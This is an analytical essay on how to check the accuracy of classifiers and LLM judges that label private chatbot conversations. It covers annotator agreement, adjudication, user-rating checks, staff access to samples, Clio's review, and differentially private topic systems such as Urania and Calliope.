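Human labellers may disagree because the category is vague, because the text doesn't contain the answer, or because somebody read carelessly. Each of these calls for a different response, but a low kappa between labellers is often taken as the ceiling for a classifier.

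Whether an assistant completed the user's task is a clear example of a vague category. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) tested a classifier for it in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*. Both labelled 300 WildChat conversations as completed, partially completed or not completed, without seeing the model's answers, and skipped some that were not in English. They agreed on 62% of the rest, with a kappa of only 0.25.

The two labellers disagreed on 97 conversations, and in 51 of these one chose "completed" while the other chose "not completed". Most of the 51 had no concrete task. For example, a user wrote "Hi" and the assistant asked what it could do. Both labels are reasonable because the definition didn't cover such conversations. If a written rule had settled all 51 disagreements, agreement would have been 82% and kappa between about 0.50 and 0.68, depending on which label the rule required.

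The model's kappa was 0.29 with one author and 0.12 with the other. The sample contained equal numbers of conversations from each of the model's three labels, although "completed" is much more common in WildChat as a whole. After adjusting for this, Hicke and Tomlinson estimated that they would agree with the model on 72% and 81% of conversations, respectively. The author with the lower kappa had the higher estimated agreement because they marked 83% of the sample as completed, and the model gives most WildChat conversations the same label.

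After reading the conversations, the researchers changed their interpretation of the completion label, which they now treat as a sign of whether the user had a concrete task. A synthetic test might well have missed this, since a model asked to write a conversation about a task will normally give the user a concrete task.

OpenAI's interaction-quality classifier looks for signs of satisfaction in the user's next message, but a user who writes "ok, now the second one" could be pleased or resigned. The annotators also saw that message, but not the assistant's reply, and their agreement with each other was only 0.20. A clearer definition would help little, because only the user knew whether they were satisfied. The model's agreement score of 0.14 is therefore weak evidence for or against the model.

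Annotators disagree about work activities mostly because the categories overlap. Chatterji and colleagues note that when a user wants a short story, one annotator might choose an activity about developing artistic content and another might choose one about writing artistic material. These activities belong to different broader groups, which helps explain why agreement was no better with 41 categories than with 332.

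Microsoft's study allowed several activities per conversation, and agreement was still moderate. Three of its authors labelled 195 real Copilot conversations after software had removed personal details. They used 95 to adjust the system and kept 100 for the final test. Kappas between pairs of people ranged from 0.41 to 0.58, and those between the model and each person from 0.34 to 0.53. The model was compared with individuals, so the majority effect doesn't inflate its scores. For the user's goal, kappa averaged 0.39 between the model and a person and 0.50 between two people, so the model was somewhat worse than a colleague. Tomlinson and colleagues say that in many cases one could argue convincingly both for and against an activity applying.

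Even that test depended partly on a model. The annotators chose from 20 candidate activities at a time, drawn from the 100 that ranked closest to a model's summary of the conversation. If the right activity ranked lower, nobody could select it, and the test could not reveal the omission. The annotators and the model also rated how much of each activity Copilot could handle, on a six-point scale. Two people's ratings differed by about one point on average, and a person's and the model's differed by slightly more. Random ratings would differ by about 1.9 points.

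Agreement also depends on who does the labelling. Two of ShareChat's authors labelled 100 English messages with 24 topics and reached a kappa of 0.70. OpenAI's annotators reached 0.47 with only seven groups, although a shorter list should normally be easier to agree on. Two co-authors probably understand their categories in much the same way, and having only English messages may have helped. OpenAI's 0.47 doesn't prove that topics are inherently hard to label. Yan and colleagues use seven groups with the same names as OpenAI's, and their classifier, a small open model, matched their final labels 82% of the time.

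Kappa can also be low when people hardly disagree. In another part of ShareChat, three authors checked whether a model had correctly listed what users wanted. All three gave the same answer about 86% of the time, but kappas between pairs ranged from 0.21 to 0.53 because nearly every item was correct. Suppose two people check 100 items and each marks five as wrong, with two in common. They agree on 94 items but would be expected to agree on 90.5 by chance, so kappa is only 0.37. Kappa is much easier to interpret when a paper also publishes the full table of answers.

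### Blind labelling and adjudication

Careless reading is the easiest cause of disagreement to fix, but researchers can easily do so in a way that favours the classifier. Wang and Sang (2026) describe making this mistake in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*. Their classifier detected whether a model's output contained an attempt to use a software tool, which is simpler than identifying a conversation's topic, but the same mistake is possible with any classifier.

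An annotator labelled 98 outputs without seeing the classifier's labels and matched it on 85, for a kappa of 0.713. The annotator then reviewed the 13 disputed outputs, this time seeing only the passage that had triggered the classifier, and changed 10 of their own labels, which raised kappa to 0.936.

Many of the changes were probably right. In 11 cases the annotator had seen a block of code near the start, taken it for a direct answer and stopped reading before the tool call. But the new kappa was not evidence of reliability, because the annotator reviewed only the 13 items where they had disagreed with the classifier, and changing those labels could only raise agreement. Settling all 13 by coin toss would have raised it from 87% to 93% on average. Nobody rechecked the 85 items where the annotator and the classifier agreed, and both may have been wrong on some of them.

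Wang and Sang then repeated the exercise more carefully, with a second annotator who labelled the same outputs without seeing anyone else's answers. The kappa between the two annotators was 0.736 overall, but 0.967 on the 62 items where both had read identical text. The first annotator's copies had been cut off at 2,400 characters, so some of the apparent disagreement arose because the annotators had read different text.

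They also set a rule in advance for adjudicating, or settling, disputed labels. A third person, who saw no one else's labels, reviewed all 15 items on which the two annotators and the classifier did not all agree. This person ruled against the classifier on six of them, which had never happened in the first review. The classifier's kappa against the final labels was 0.871. Its precision on the items it had flagged most confidently was 0.90, compared with 0.95 under the one-sided review.

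For conversations, the safest order is to have people label independently, settle their disagreements, and only then look at the classifier's answers. Yan and colleagues settled disagreements between their two annotators before scoring the classifier. OpenAI's tie-breaking rule likewise depended on the people's answers, not the model's. Also reviewing a random sample of the items on which everyone agreed would catch some shared mistakes.

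### Checks that need no reader

Users often know things about their conversations that no annotator can work out, such as whether the answer helped. Companies can use what users report without anyone reading the conversations, which lets them check a classifier on private data instead of a public substitute.

OpenAI compared its classifier for interaction quality with users' own ratings. Chatterji and colleagues sampled one in 10,000 ChatGPT conversations from June 2024 to June 2025 and kept those in which the user had rated a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and then sent another message. This left about 60,000 ratings, 86% of them thumbs-up. After a thumbs-up, the classifier labelled the user's next message good 9.5 times as often as bad. After a thumbs-down, it chose the two labels about equally often.

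The classifier therefore detects some real dissatisfaction, despite its kappa of 0.14 with human annotators, but it misses a great deal. If it answers "unknown" equally often after both kinds of rating, and those answers are excluded, it would label about 15 of every 100 rated replies as bad, close to the 14 that users marked down. However, users would have disliked only about seven of those 15. The totals nearly match because the replies it wrongly labels as bad almost offset the bad replies it misses, which might not happen for another topic or in another year. Users who rate replies may also differ from those who don't, as Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge.

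Microsoft compared users' ratings with the output of its task-completion classifier. Hicke and Tomlinson's own labels for task completion agreed with each other with a kappa of only 0.25. For each work activity, Tomlinson and colleagues compared the share of conversations that the classifier called complete with the share of ratings that were positive. The correlation was above 0.75, so the classifier seems useful for finding the activities in which Copilot does better or worse. But the correlation is little evidence that the completion rates themselves are accurate, because it would be the same if the classifier overstated completion by 20 percentage points for every activity. Tomlinson and colleagues also warn that people who use Copilot for some tasks may rate it more harshly than people who use it for others.

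Surveys can measure attitudes that a thumbs-up does not capture. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, ran 25 classifiers for emotional cues, such as loneliness or affection towards the assistant, on more than three million conversations that no person read. They also invited users to answer a short survey, and about 400 respondents had enough of their conversations in English to compare their answers with the classifiers' results. Respondents who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend tended to have a larger share of their conversations flagged for loneliness, dependence and similar themes. The classifiers also found that these respondents expressed affection and sought support more often.

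This pattern would be unlikely if the classifiers were picking up noise, but it doesn't show that any particular conversation got the right label or that the overall rates are correct. The survey was voluntary and appeared only on ChatGPT's website, while the study concerned a voice feature that was at first available only on phones. People may also misjudge their own habits. Phang and colleagues therefore present their results as descriptions of broad patterns, not as precise judgments of single conversations.

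Facts that users give when they register can also help check a classifier. In OpenAI's study, the share of messages labelled as work rose with age but fell to 16% among users who said they were 66 or older, many of whom have presumably retired. The classifier worked from the messages and not from the user's stated age, so the drop suggests that it detects real differences in work use. Even if none of this group's messages were for work, the classifier would have mislabelled only 16% of them, and if some were for work, its error rate on the rest is probably lower. Specificity in this group is therefore probably at least 0.84, though it could be lower among younger people, whose schoolwork can look like office work.

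The most direct check would be to ask users about particular conversations. Phang and colleagues came close in a second study, a four-week trial in which 981 people agreed to have their conversations analysed and regularly filled in questionnaires about their feelings and habits. The trial produced 31,857 conversations, but these were not typical because the participants were paid and many were given topics to discuss. Participants also answered questions about themselves, not about the purpose of each conversation.

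A company could instead show a random sample of users one question at the end of a conversation, such as "Was this for your job?", and store only the answer beside the classifier's label. A café owner who had sent eight messages about rent could answer easily, while an annotator reading those messages might have to guess. Many users would ignore the question, and those who answered might use the assistant differently from those who didn't. The company could check for this by comparing the classifier's labels for the two groups, but that would not show whether the classifier makes more mistakes on conversations from users who didn't answer.

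## The case for letting a few authorised staff read a small sample

Unlike user questions and shared chats, a random sample of the private conversations does not depend on who chooses to take part. It contains each kind of user and topic in about the same proportion as the full data, and anyone can calculate its likely sampling error. Supporters would let a few authorised employees read such a sample, compare their own labels with the classifier's, and publish only the error rates.

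The other checks mostly assume that a classifier makes similar mistakes on different text. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a recent Anthropic pilot that showed how this assumption can fail. Three outside research groups each wrote questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations, using Clio (now called Anthropic Insights). The groups could not read the conversations, so they first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could compare Claude's answers with the text. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations. Anthropic concedes that such errors are "hard to catch" because no one can read the conversations.

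Anthropic's staff withheld all the answers to one of the University of Oxford group's questions. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), they strongly suspected that the question's wording had led to misleading descriptions. They had only the descriptions to judge from. Reading 20 or 30 of the conversations would probably have shown whether they were right.

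Supporters also argue that reading a small sample reduces privacy only slightly. If a company publishes totals from a million conversations and its staff read 400 of them, each conversation has a 1 in 2,500 chance of being read. The company already stores the text, so no new organisation receives it.

### Clio's manual review

Tamkin and colleagues included a check of this kind in their 2024 paper on Clio. Raters read 200 conversations from Claude's free and Pro plans, without the accompanying metadata. Half were drawn at random from all conversations, and half at random from those whose last turn Anthropic's automated safety tools had flagged as potentially harmful. The raters judged whether Claude's summary of each conversation was accurate. Reviewers also checked whether the titles of Clio's groups fitted their contents.

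| Check | Number checked | Accurate, random data | Accurate, flagged data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of conversations | 200 | 93% | 98% |
| Titles of lowest-level groups | 200 or 183 | 99% | 96% |
| Titles of higher-level groups | 183 | 95% | 99% |

Tamkin and colleagues give a combined figure of 96% for the summaries. But flagged conversations made up half of this sample and presumably make up far less of ordinary use, so 93% is the better guide to Clio's published totals. Most of the errors came from long conversations, where the summary left out some requests but usually kept the more harmful ones.

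The reviewers also checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to the lowest-level groups. On average, 3% of the conversations in a group did not clearly belong there. The paper gives the number of groups as 200 in one sentence and 183 in the next, and its breakdown (100 groups from random data and 83 from flagged data) supports 183. More importantly, averaging across groups gives a group of 50 conversations the same weight as a group of 5,000, so the share of all conversations in the wrong group could be higher or lower than 3%.

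The paper's examples suggest that the reviewers compared each group with the summaries, not the full conversations. If so, a conversation with an inaccurate summary would pass this check if the summary suited the group. If summary errors and grouping errors are independent, about 90% of ordinary conversations (0.93 × 0.97) have both an accurate summary and a suitable group.

The raters and Claude also scored the same 200 conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. The two sets of scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.84, where 1 would mean that both ranked the conversations in the same order. Tamkin and colleagues then treated Claude's scores as ground truth when looking for mistakes by Anthropic's safety classifiers in a sample of 500,000 conversations.

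The correlation of 0.84 is weaker support for that step than it looks. Like the correlation in Microsoft's Copilot study, it would hardly change if Claude's scores were all too high. Half the sample was also flagged, which makes it easier to rank than ordinary traffic, where most conversations are harmless and the differences between them are small. Tamkin and colleagues reasonably chose a rank correlation because they needed the scores only for comparisons, but it does not measure how many conversations are truly concerning.

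The rating procedure may also have raised the scores, because raters saw Claude's summary and only had to accept or reject it. Raters who first wrote their own summaries might have noticed more omissions. Tamkin and colleagues do not report how many raters took part or how often they agreed, so the 93% could reflect one lenient person's standards.

### What a few hundred conversations can show

If raters accept 93 of 100 summaries, the true rate is probably between 86% and 97% (the 95% interval). For flagged conversations, where raters accepted 98 summaries, the interval is 93% to 99%. The two intervals overlap, so the review does not establish that Clio summarizes flagged conversations better than ordinary ones.

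Larger samples narrow the interval, but slowly. The last two columns of this table concern a category that makes up 1% of conversations.

| Conversations read | 95% interval if 93% are correct | Expected examples of the category | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86–97% | 1 | 37% |
| 200 | 89–96% | 2 | 13% |
| 400 | 90–95% | 4 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 91–94% | 10 | under 0.01% |

A few hundred conversations are enough to correct the total for a large category. In the worked example in the first section, the model labelled 40 of 100 messages as work and the person labelled 35, and they disagreed on 15. Suppose staff read 400 random private messages and find the same pattern. The model then over-counts work by 5 percentage points, and the standard error of that estimate is

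√((0.15 − 0.05²) / 400) = 0.019

where 0.15 is the share of messages on which the person and the model disagree. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 3.8 points. The company could therefore correct its published 40% to 35%, give or take 3.8 points, without assuming anything about how the classifier performs on other data. With only 100 messages the margin would be 7.5 points, and the staff could not tell whether the model over-counted at all. The correction does depend on the readers' own labels being right.

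Rare categories are much harder to validate. Suppose a classifier gives a label to 1% of conversations. Staff read 200 of these and find that 160 deserve the label, so precision is about 0.80, and correctly labelled conversations make up about 0.8% of the total. To look for missed cases, they read 800 random conversations without the label and find none that deserve it. When a sample of *n* contains no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, so up to about 0.37% of unlabelled conversations could be missed cases. The category's true prevalence could therefore be anywhere from about 0.8% to 1.2% of all conversations, and the classifier's sensitivity anywhere from about 0.68 to 1. After reading 1,000 conversations, the staff know the precision fairly well but the sensitivity only roughly.

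Some of the most important categories are rarer still. *Who's in Charge?* estimated that 0.076% of Claude conversations had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. A random sample of 1,300 conversations would contain about one example.

### The case for reading nothing

OpenAI's study of ChatGPT followed a stricter rule. The HBS AI Institute, a Harvard Business School centre associated with one of the study's authors, quotes the rule: "No member of the research team ever saw the content of user messages." It covers the research team, not necessarily everyone at OpenAI, but users can understand it more easily than a promise that only a few people will read only a few messages.

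User trust is probably the best reason to bar staff from reading conversations. In November 2026, Tom's Guide's *Real people at AI companies may be reading your private chats* advised readers on how to protect themselves. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that some users may find even Clio invasive, although its research reports contain no conversations. If people avoid sensitive subjects because staff might read their chats, reading a sample could also change the behaviour researchers want to measure.

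Either allowing or banning staff access to conversations sets a precedent. A company that lets staff read conversations to test a classifier may find it harder to refuse the next request, perhaps from a product team. But researchers who copy a ban will find it harder to measure the classifiers' mistakes. The United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* credits the study with setting "a new standard" for ethical research by never exposing raw messages. It also warns that the classifiers can make mistakes, especially on nuanced or multilingual conversations.

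Staff who read the sample may also accidentally learn who a user is. At the 10% rate that Clio's privacy check found, a sample of 400 conversations would include about 40 with identifying details. Removing names beforehand helps only partly. In the study of ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, also called *How People Use ChatGPT*, a program removed names and contact details in the participant's browser before upload. The researchers still found that no automatic method reliably removes life events, workplaces and mentions of other people. They decided against publishing the conversations but will let academics apply to use part of the data, under an agreement not to identify anyone or share the data.

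Those conversations were histories covering several years, linked to each person's age, gender and country. A single conversation without account details reveals much less, although a reader who lived near the café owner might recognise the café. The risk of exposure is a good reason to limit how many people read and what they can see, but a weaker reason to forbid all reading. The objection about trust is harder to answer, because it depends on what the company has promised its users. If it has told them that nobody will read their conversations, it cannot fairly make an exception later for validation.

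### Who may read Claude conversations

The technical means for a controlled check already exist. When Anthropic built Clio, it kept raw conversations in a restricted environment that a few authorised staff could enter. Clio can also open example conversations from a group, though Anthropic limits this feature to public or synthetic data and to employees with an authorised business need.

Under Anthropic's current rules for consumer accounts, employees cannot access conversations unless a user agrees to share one when giving feedback, or designated members of the Trust and Safety team need to review one to enforce the usage policy. Neither exception covers testing a research classifier on ordinary conversations, so repeating the half of Clio's review that used randomly chosen conversations would seem to require users' consent.

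Anthropic may already have consent from many users. Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* explains that users who let the company use their chats to improve Claude also allow some human review. The company first separates these chats from the user's ID and limits access to a small number of people involved in training models. A sample of these chats would probably resemble ordinary Claude use much more closely than WildChat does, though users who allow this may differ from those who refuse. Anthropic also promises to use the data only to make Claude better, and it is debatable whether checking a published statistic does that.

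For its 2025 study of emotional conversations, Anthropic tested its classifiers on feedback data from users who had explicitly opted in to sharing (Anthropic, *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”*, 2025). Three raters labelled 11 conversations, settled their differences, and then labelled 100 in total. Claude agreed with them on 93.9% of labels for whether a conversation was mainly about producing content, 89.8% for whether Claude had pushed back, and 84.3% for the type of emotional conversation. All three figures exceeded the study's target of 80%.

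The sample was consented rather than random, and people who send feedback or report a bug have probably had an unusually good or bad experience. The study's main result also depends on a rare category, since it found that only 2.9% of conversations were emotional in the relevant sense. If the classifiers wrongly included 1% of the other conversations, about a third of that 2.9% would be mistakes, and a test on 100 conversations is too small to rule this out.

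The 2026 disempowerment study had an even smaller test. One person rated 50 conversations on seven attributes, each with four levels from "none" to "severe". Claude gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The second figure is weak evidence, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". *Who's in Charge?* states that nobody viewed user data without permission, so any users' conversations in the test came from people who had agreed.

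Clio's 2024 review tested descriptions of what conversations were about, so it cannot fill these gaps. Anthropic now warns against citing the review's accuracy figures for judgments about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions. The Oxford group's research on how people feel while using Claude relies on such judgments.

Anthropic already lets eligible companies that use Claude through its API request a record of every time an Anthropic employee views their content. According to Anthropic's *Access Transparency*, each entry arrives within two business days and gives the employee's department and the reason, but not their name. The only permitted reasons are a safety review and the investigation of an incident, and the service does not cover consumer accounts. If Anthropic extended the service to consumer accounts and added classifier validation as a third reason, an outside auditor could check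 that staff had read only as many conversations as Anthropic had promised.

### Workplace and customer-service logs

Researchers can test classifiers much more thoroughly when an organisation already keeps readable logs. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a medical-device company in China that required about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. The company logged the full text of every query. The researchers used a model to sort them into clearly work-related, weakly work-related, and personal or off-task, using categories adapted from OpenAI's study.

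Three annotators labelled 1,000 random queries from the same logs, and the model's agreement with their majority label was κ = 0.815. OpenAI's classifier scored almost the same on work use, 0.83, but was tested on 149 messages from WildChat. The larger sample should make the interval around the workplace score roughly 2.6 times narrower. More importantly, the 1,000 queries came from the data that the study describes, so nobody has to assume that a result from other data applies to it. As in OpenAI's test, comparing the model with a majority label makes it look better than it is.

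The good score may not apply to a public assistant, because the model received each employee's position, branch and department, as well as the company's line of business. A classifier for ChatGPT usually has to guess a user's job from the messages. Gong and colleagues could also learn little from this sample about the weakly work-related category, which made up about 3% of all queries and so would have supplied only about 30 of the 1,000.

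Customer-service logs can also show what happened after a conversation ended. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, had full transcripts of 680,676 chats from Alibaba's shopping site Taobao. They could link each chat to the customer's rating, if there was one, and to whether the customer came back about the same problem within seven days. A researcher with this kind of data can read a chat that a classifier labelled as resolved and check whether the customer came back. Customers who write to a help desk also expect its staff to read their messages, while people confiding in an assistant generally do not.

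## The case for formal privacy guarantees with models as judges

Some researchers at Google believe nobody should read private conversations, and they want every published summary to carry a mathematical limit on what it can reveal about any one conversation. Their systems Urania (2025) and Calliope (October 2026) discover topics under such a limit. To test the quality of the topics, the researchers run the systems on public data and score the results with automatic measures and LLM judges.

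Clio protects privacy by instructing its models to leave out private details, setting a minimum group size, and having another model do a final check. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen et al., 2025) objects that this protection depends on how well a particular model follows instructions, which may change with the next version. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) and *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) have since found private details leaking into summaries of groups of conversations. Anthropic commissioned an audit of the data from its 2026 pilot with outside researchers, and the testers could not identify any user, but *CLIOPATRA* argues that the audit assumed too weak an attacker.

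Tamkin and colleagues considered formal privacy guarantees in 2024 and judged them difficult to apply to a system that publishes detailed descriptions. Urania avoids this difficulty by giving up much of that detail. The model that names a group receives only a few keywords, never the conversations or their summaries.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Suppose a system runs twice, once on a set of conversations *x* and once on a set *x′* that differs only by one added or removed conversation. The system M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every possible set of outputs E,

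Pr[M(*x*) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(*x′*) ∈ E] + δ

One conversation can multiply the chance of any published result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. In Calliope's tests, δ was one in a million.

If a title about sleeping pills would have a 1% chance of appearing without the conversation in which the café owner asked about one, including that conversation can raise the chance to at most about 1.1% with ε = 0.1, 2.7% with ε = 1, and 99% with ε = 5. Real systems usually leak less than these worst cases, but a guarantee with a large ε is weak.

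Systems usually meet the condition by adding random noise to counts. Two rules then apply, which *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) explains for general readers. First, anything computed from a protected result stays protected, so a model can write a title from noisy keyword counts without increasing the total ε. Second, each new analysis of the conversations adds its own ε to the total, so designers treat ε as a budget and decide which steps should use it.

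### How Urania and Calliope spend the budget

Like Clio, Urania summarises each conversation and turns the summary into an embedding. It then divides its privacy budget among three steps. The first is a private version of k-means, which publishes the centres of the groups but not which conversations belong to them. The second adds noise to the size of each group and drops groups whose noisy size is too small. In the third, a model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most common keywords.

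At the strictest setting that Liu and colleagues tested, the noise typically changes a keyword count by about seven, so Urania might record a count of 33 or 47 for a keyword that appears in 40 conversations. Noise can also push an empty group past the size threshold. Urania then gives the empty group random keywords, and a model writes a title for it.

Building the keyword list from private data adds 1 to ε. Including this, the total ε ranged from 17 at the loosest setting to 5 at the strictest, which the paper calls "high privacy".

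Cohen and colleagues designed Calliope to avoid private clustering, which works badly when the privacy budget is small. Calliope builds a hierarchy of topics from the top down. A model writes a summary and five keywords for each conversation, and Calliope counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and discards keywords that fall below a threshold. Another model proposes topics from the remaining keywords, and a third step assigns each summary to a topic. Calliope then repeats the counting, naming and assigning inside each topic.

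Calliope divides its privacy budget evenly among the levels, and within each level between keyword counts and group sizes. With ε = 1 and two levels, each set of counts gets 0.25. Ten topics on the same level use no more of the budget than one, because each conversation belongs to only one of them. As the budget shrinks, fewer keywords survive and the topics become more general, until the model generates categories without any data.

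Both guarantees protect individual conversations rather than everything a person has said across conversations. If the café owner had 50 conversations in the data, the limit on what the results reveal about those conversations together could be 50 times weaker. Both teams list protection for whole users as future work.

Liu and colleagues also tried to measure the protection empirically. They planted a sensitive medical conversation in half of 200 runs, each on about 100 synthetic conversations, and tested whether the published summaries revealed its presence. The detector's AUC was 0.53 for Urania and 0.58 for a non-private system, where 0.5 is guessing. With 200 runs, each figure has a margin of error of about 0.08, so the experiment can't distinguish the two systems, although Knop and Liu present it as evidence that Urania's protection is significantly stronger. Urania also ran with ε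 = 21, at which the formal guarantee is almost meaningless.

### Why accuracy scores can reveal private information

Publishing a score computed on private conversations can also reveal information about a particular person's conversation. Suppose a company reports that its classifier labelled 47 of the 50 conversations in a group correctly. The café owner then deletes one conversation, and the company's new report gives 47 of 49. Anyone who knows about the deletion learns that the conversation was in that group and that the classifier mislabelled it. Cohen and colleagues note that publishing their quality measures unaltered would break the privacy guarantee, but they treat protecting such scores as outside the scope of their paper.

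Protecting one overall score would distort it only slightly. If a company set aside ε = 0.1 for that score, the noise would typically be about 14 correct answers, or 1.4 percentage points on a test of 1,000 conversations. For a single group of 150 conversations, the same noise is more than nine points, too much to tell whether the classifier does well or only moderately well on that group. A company could therefore publish a useful accuracy figure for its classifier as a whole, but not for each small topic.

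The labels still have to be checked for accuracy, but the Google researchers' rule doesn't allow a person to do this by reading private text. Both teams tested on public data, where exact scores harm no one and people may read everything. The formal guarantee therefore solves the privacy problem, but the accuracy problem remains much the same as it was for those who use WildChat.

### Urania lost most topics and the judge did not notice

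Liu and colleagues ran Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and used two main measures to compare its results with those of Simple-Clio, their own non-private imitation of Clio.

For topic overlap, a program extracted topics from both sets of group summaries and measured how many of Simple-Clio's topics also appeared in Urania's. For the preference test, an LLM judge received one conversation and each system's summary of the group containing it, in random order, and chose the better summary.

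| Urania's setting | Total ε | Topic overlap | Judge preferred Urania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low privacy | 17 | 0.723 | 62% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 0.461 | 65% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 0.271 | 69% |
| High privacy | 5 | 0.078 | 64% |

With no noise at all, the overlap was 0.907, so noise accounts for most of the loss. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the loosest setting to 300 at the strictest. Liu and colleagues mainly blame the private clustering, which placed many centres where there were no conversations. They could not determine which kinds of topic disappeared. In tests with other keyword lists, the judge favoured Urania in 68–70% of comparisons, which puts the range across all settings at 62–70%.

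A judge that receives one conversation at a time cannot detect a missing topic. Suppose Simple-Clio has a group for letters to landlords and Urania has only "Business and personal correspondence". For the café owner's conversation, the judge might reasonably choose the broader title, because a café's rent is partly a business matter. It might do the same for a tenant's complaint and a student's cover letter. Each choice is defensible, but together they hide Urania's failure to show that people ask for help with landlords.

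The two measures also weight topics differently. The overlap counts every topic once, however small. The preference test samples conversations, so a topic with one conversation in 1,000 affects about one comparison in 1,000. Urania could lose hundreds of rare topics while the preference rate barely changed. Those losses matter most to someone who wants to discover unexpected uses of an assistant.

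Another of the paper's measures has the same limitation. It finds the Simple-Clio summary closest to each Urania summary and averages the similarities. The average was 0.750 at the loosest setting and 0.774 at the strictest, higher than the 0.759 without noise. Three hundred general titles can all resemble something in a much longer list, even if much of that list has no counterpart among them. Like precision, the measure leaves out these unmatched summaries, which topic overlap counts because it works like sensitivity.

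Topic overlap is also limited because it treats Simple-Clio's topics as correct. If Simple-Clio invented a topic, Urania would score lower for leaving it out. The overlap measures how much information the noise removed, not how accurate either system was.

Preference also measures only relative quality. When an LLM judge scored the summaries separately from 1 to 5, both systems averaged below 1.4, with Urania slightly ahead. In one example, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. Simple-Clio's title was "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania's was "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", perhaps because "Russian" was not on the keyword list.

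Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge favored Urania's summaries because common keywords made them concise and focused. In an appendix, they add that people might be better at noticing the lost detail, and they call for human evaluation. Knop and Liu's account for general readers gives only the first explanation. It seems at least as likely that the judge overlooked the lost detail, given titles like the one for the question about Russian.

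### How Cohen and colleagues tested Calliope

Cohen and colleagues compared Calliope with Urania and their own version of Clio, using three tests in which the judge receives several items at once:

- **Guess the odd one out.** The judge receives five summaries from one group and one from another, and has to find the intruder. Guessing succeeds one time in six.
- **Guess the cluster.** The judge receives five summaries from one group and several group descriptions, and has to choose the description that belongs to them.
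- **Side-by-side comparison.** The judge receives the same few summaries as two systems grouped and named them, and chooses the better arrangement. The researchers deliberately pick summaries that the systems grouped differently.

The first test measures whether groups are coherent, and the second measures whether their names fit. Calliope did about as well as Urania on the first and much better on the second, and judges also preferred it when shown the two side by side. Calliope used half of Urania's privacy budget in each comparison.

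The first two tests are more informative than asking which of two summaries is better, because they have right answers. But they are easier than the decisions a classifier makes. The intruder and the wrong descriptions come from randomly chosen groups, so the judge will usually have to separate unrelated topics, such as rent and Python code, and rarely similar ones, such as tenants' letters and small-business finance. The café owner's conversation falls on the boundary between those last two.

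Judges also read model-written summaries instead of the original text. If a summary mentions the landlord but omits the sleeping pill, the conversation can pass all three tests. The side-by-side test could expose a badly fitting name, but it covers at most two groups from each system, so a judge can't tell how many topics are missing.

The test data differ from assistant conversations too. Cohen and colleagues used six public datasets: short requests in 52 languages, English queries with 150 purposes, questions to an online bank, tweets, film reviews and Reuters news stories. None contains long exchanges in which a user changes the subject, which Clio had the most trouble summarising. Some of the datasets have human labels, and Calliope's groups matched these better than Urania's. However, Cohen and colleagues warn that the labels may record a different distinction from the one a system uses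 to group the texts. If people labelled film reviews as positive or negative, a system that correctly sorts them by genre will score badly.

Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash both wrote the group names and served as a judge, so it might favour names in its own style. Cohen and colleagues considered this a risk mainly for the side-by-side test, which depends on taste. They repeated that test with three judges from other developers (DeepSeek, Qwen and Phi-4) on all six datasets, and with human raters on three. This is a much better safeguard than a single judge, and the human raters are especially valuable because models from different companies can share tendencies, as Vera Pichardo found with Claude and GPT-4o. But the raters could take part only because the data were public, and they too read the model's summaries.

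### Testing the judge itself

Clio's privacy auditor shows how researchers can test a judge before relying on it. The auditor is a model that rates text from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies no one). A score of 3 means the details might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people, and scores of 3 or higher count as acceptable.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the auditor on 1,237 examples with known answers. They took 607 acceptable summaries from a real Clio run and made 630 unacceptable ones by adding fictional names, addresses and other private details to summaries like these. The auditor classified 98% correctly and got about 25 wrong. They don't report how many of these errors were missed leaks and how many were false alarms. If all were missed leaks, the auditor overlooked about 4% of the unacceptable summaries.

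The same auditor found identifying details in about 10% of raw Claude conversations, about 1.5% of the individual summaries and none of the final group summaries. The 98% supports these figures only for leaks that resemble the planted ones. The auditor is also Clio's last filter, so a type of leak it cannot recognise would pass the filter and go uncounted.

Researchers could test a judge of topics in the same way, by planting faults. They could delete a third of a system's groups, move the conversations to the nearest remaining ones, and check whether the judge's scores fall. Urania's results are close to such a test. The number of groups fell by more than 90%, and the judge's preference for Urania rose from 62% to 64%. Researchers should not use a judge to measure coverage if its scores don't fall after a loss that large. It would be better to give a judge the complete list of titles and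 a few hundred conversations, and ask which conversations have no suitable title.

### Classifying text inside secure hardware

Google has also built a system in which its own staff cannot watch the classifier run. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes its use in Recorder, a voice-recording app for Pixel phones. Users who have turned on the "Improve for everyone" setting contribute some of their transcripts.

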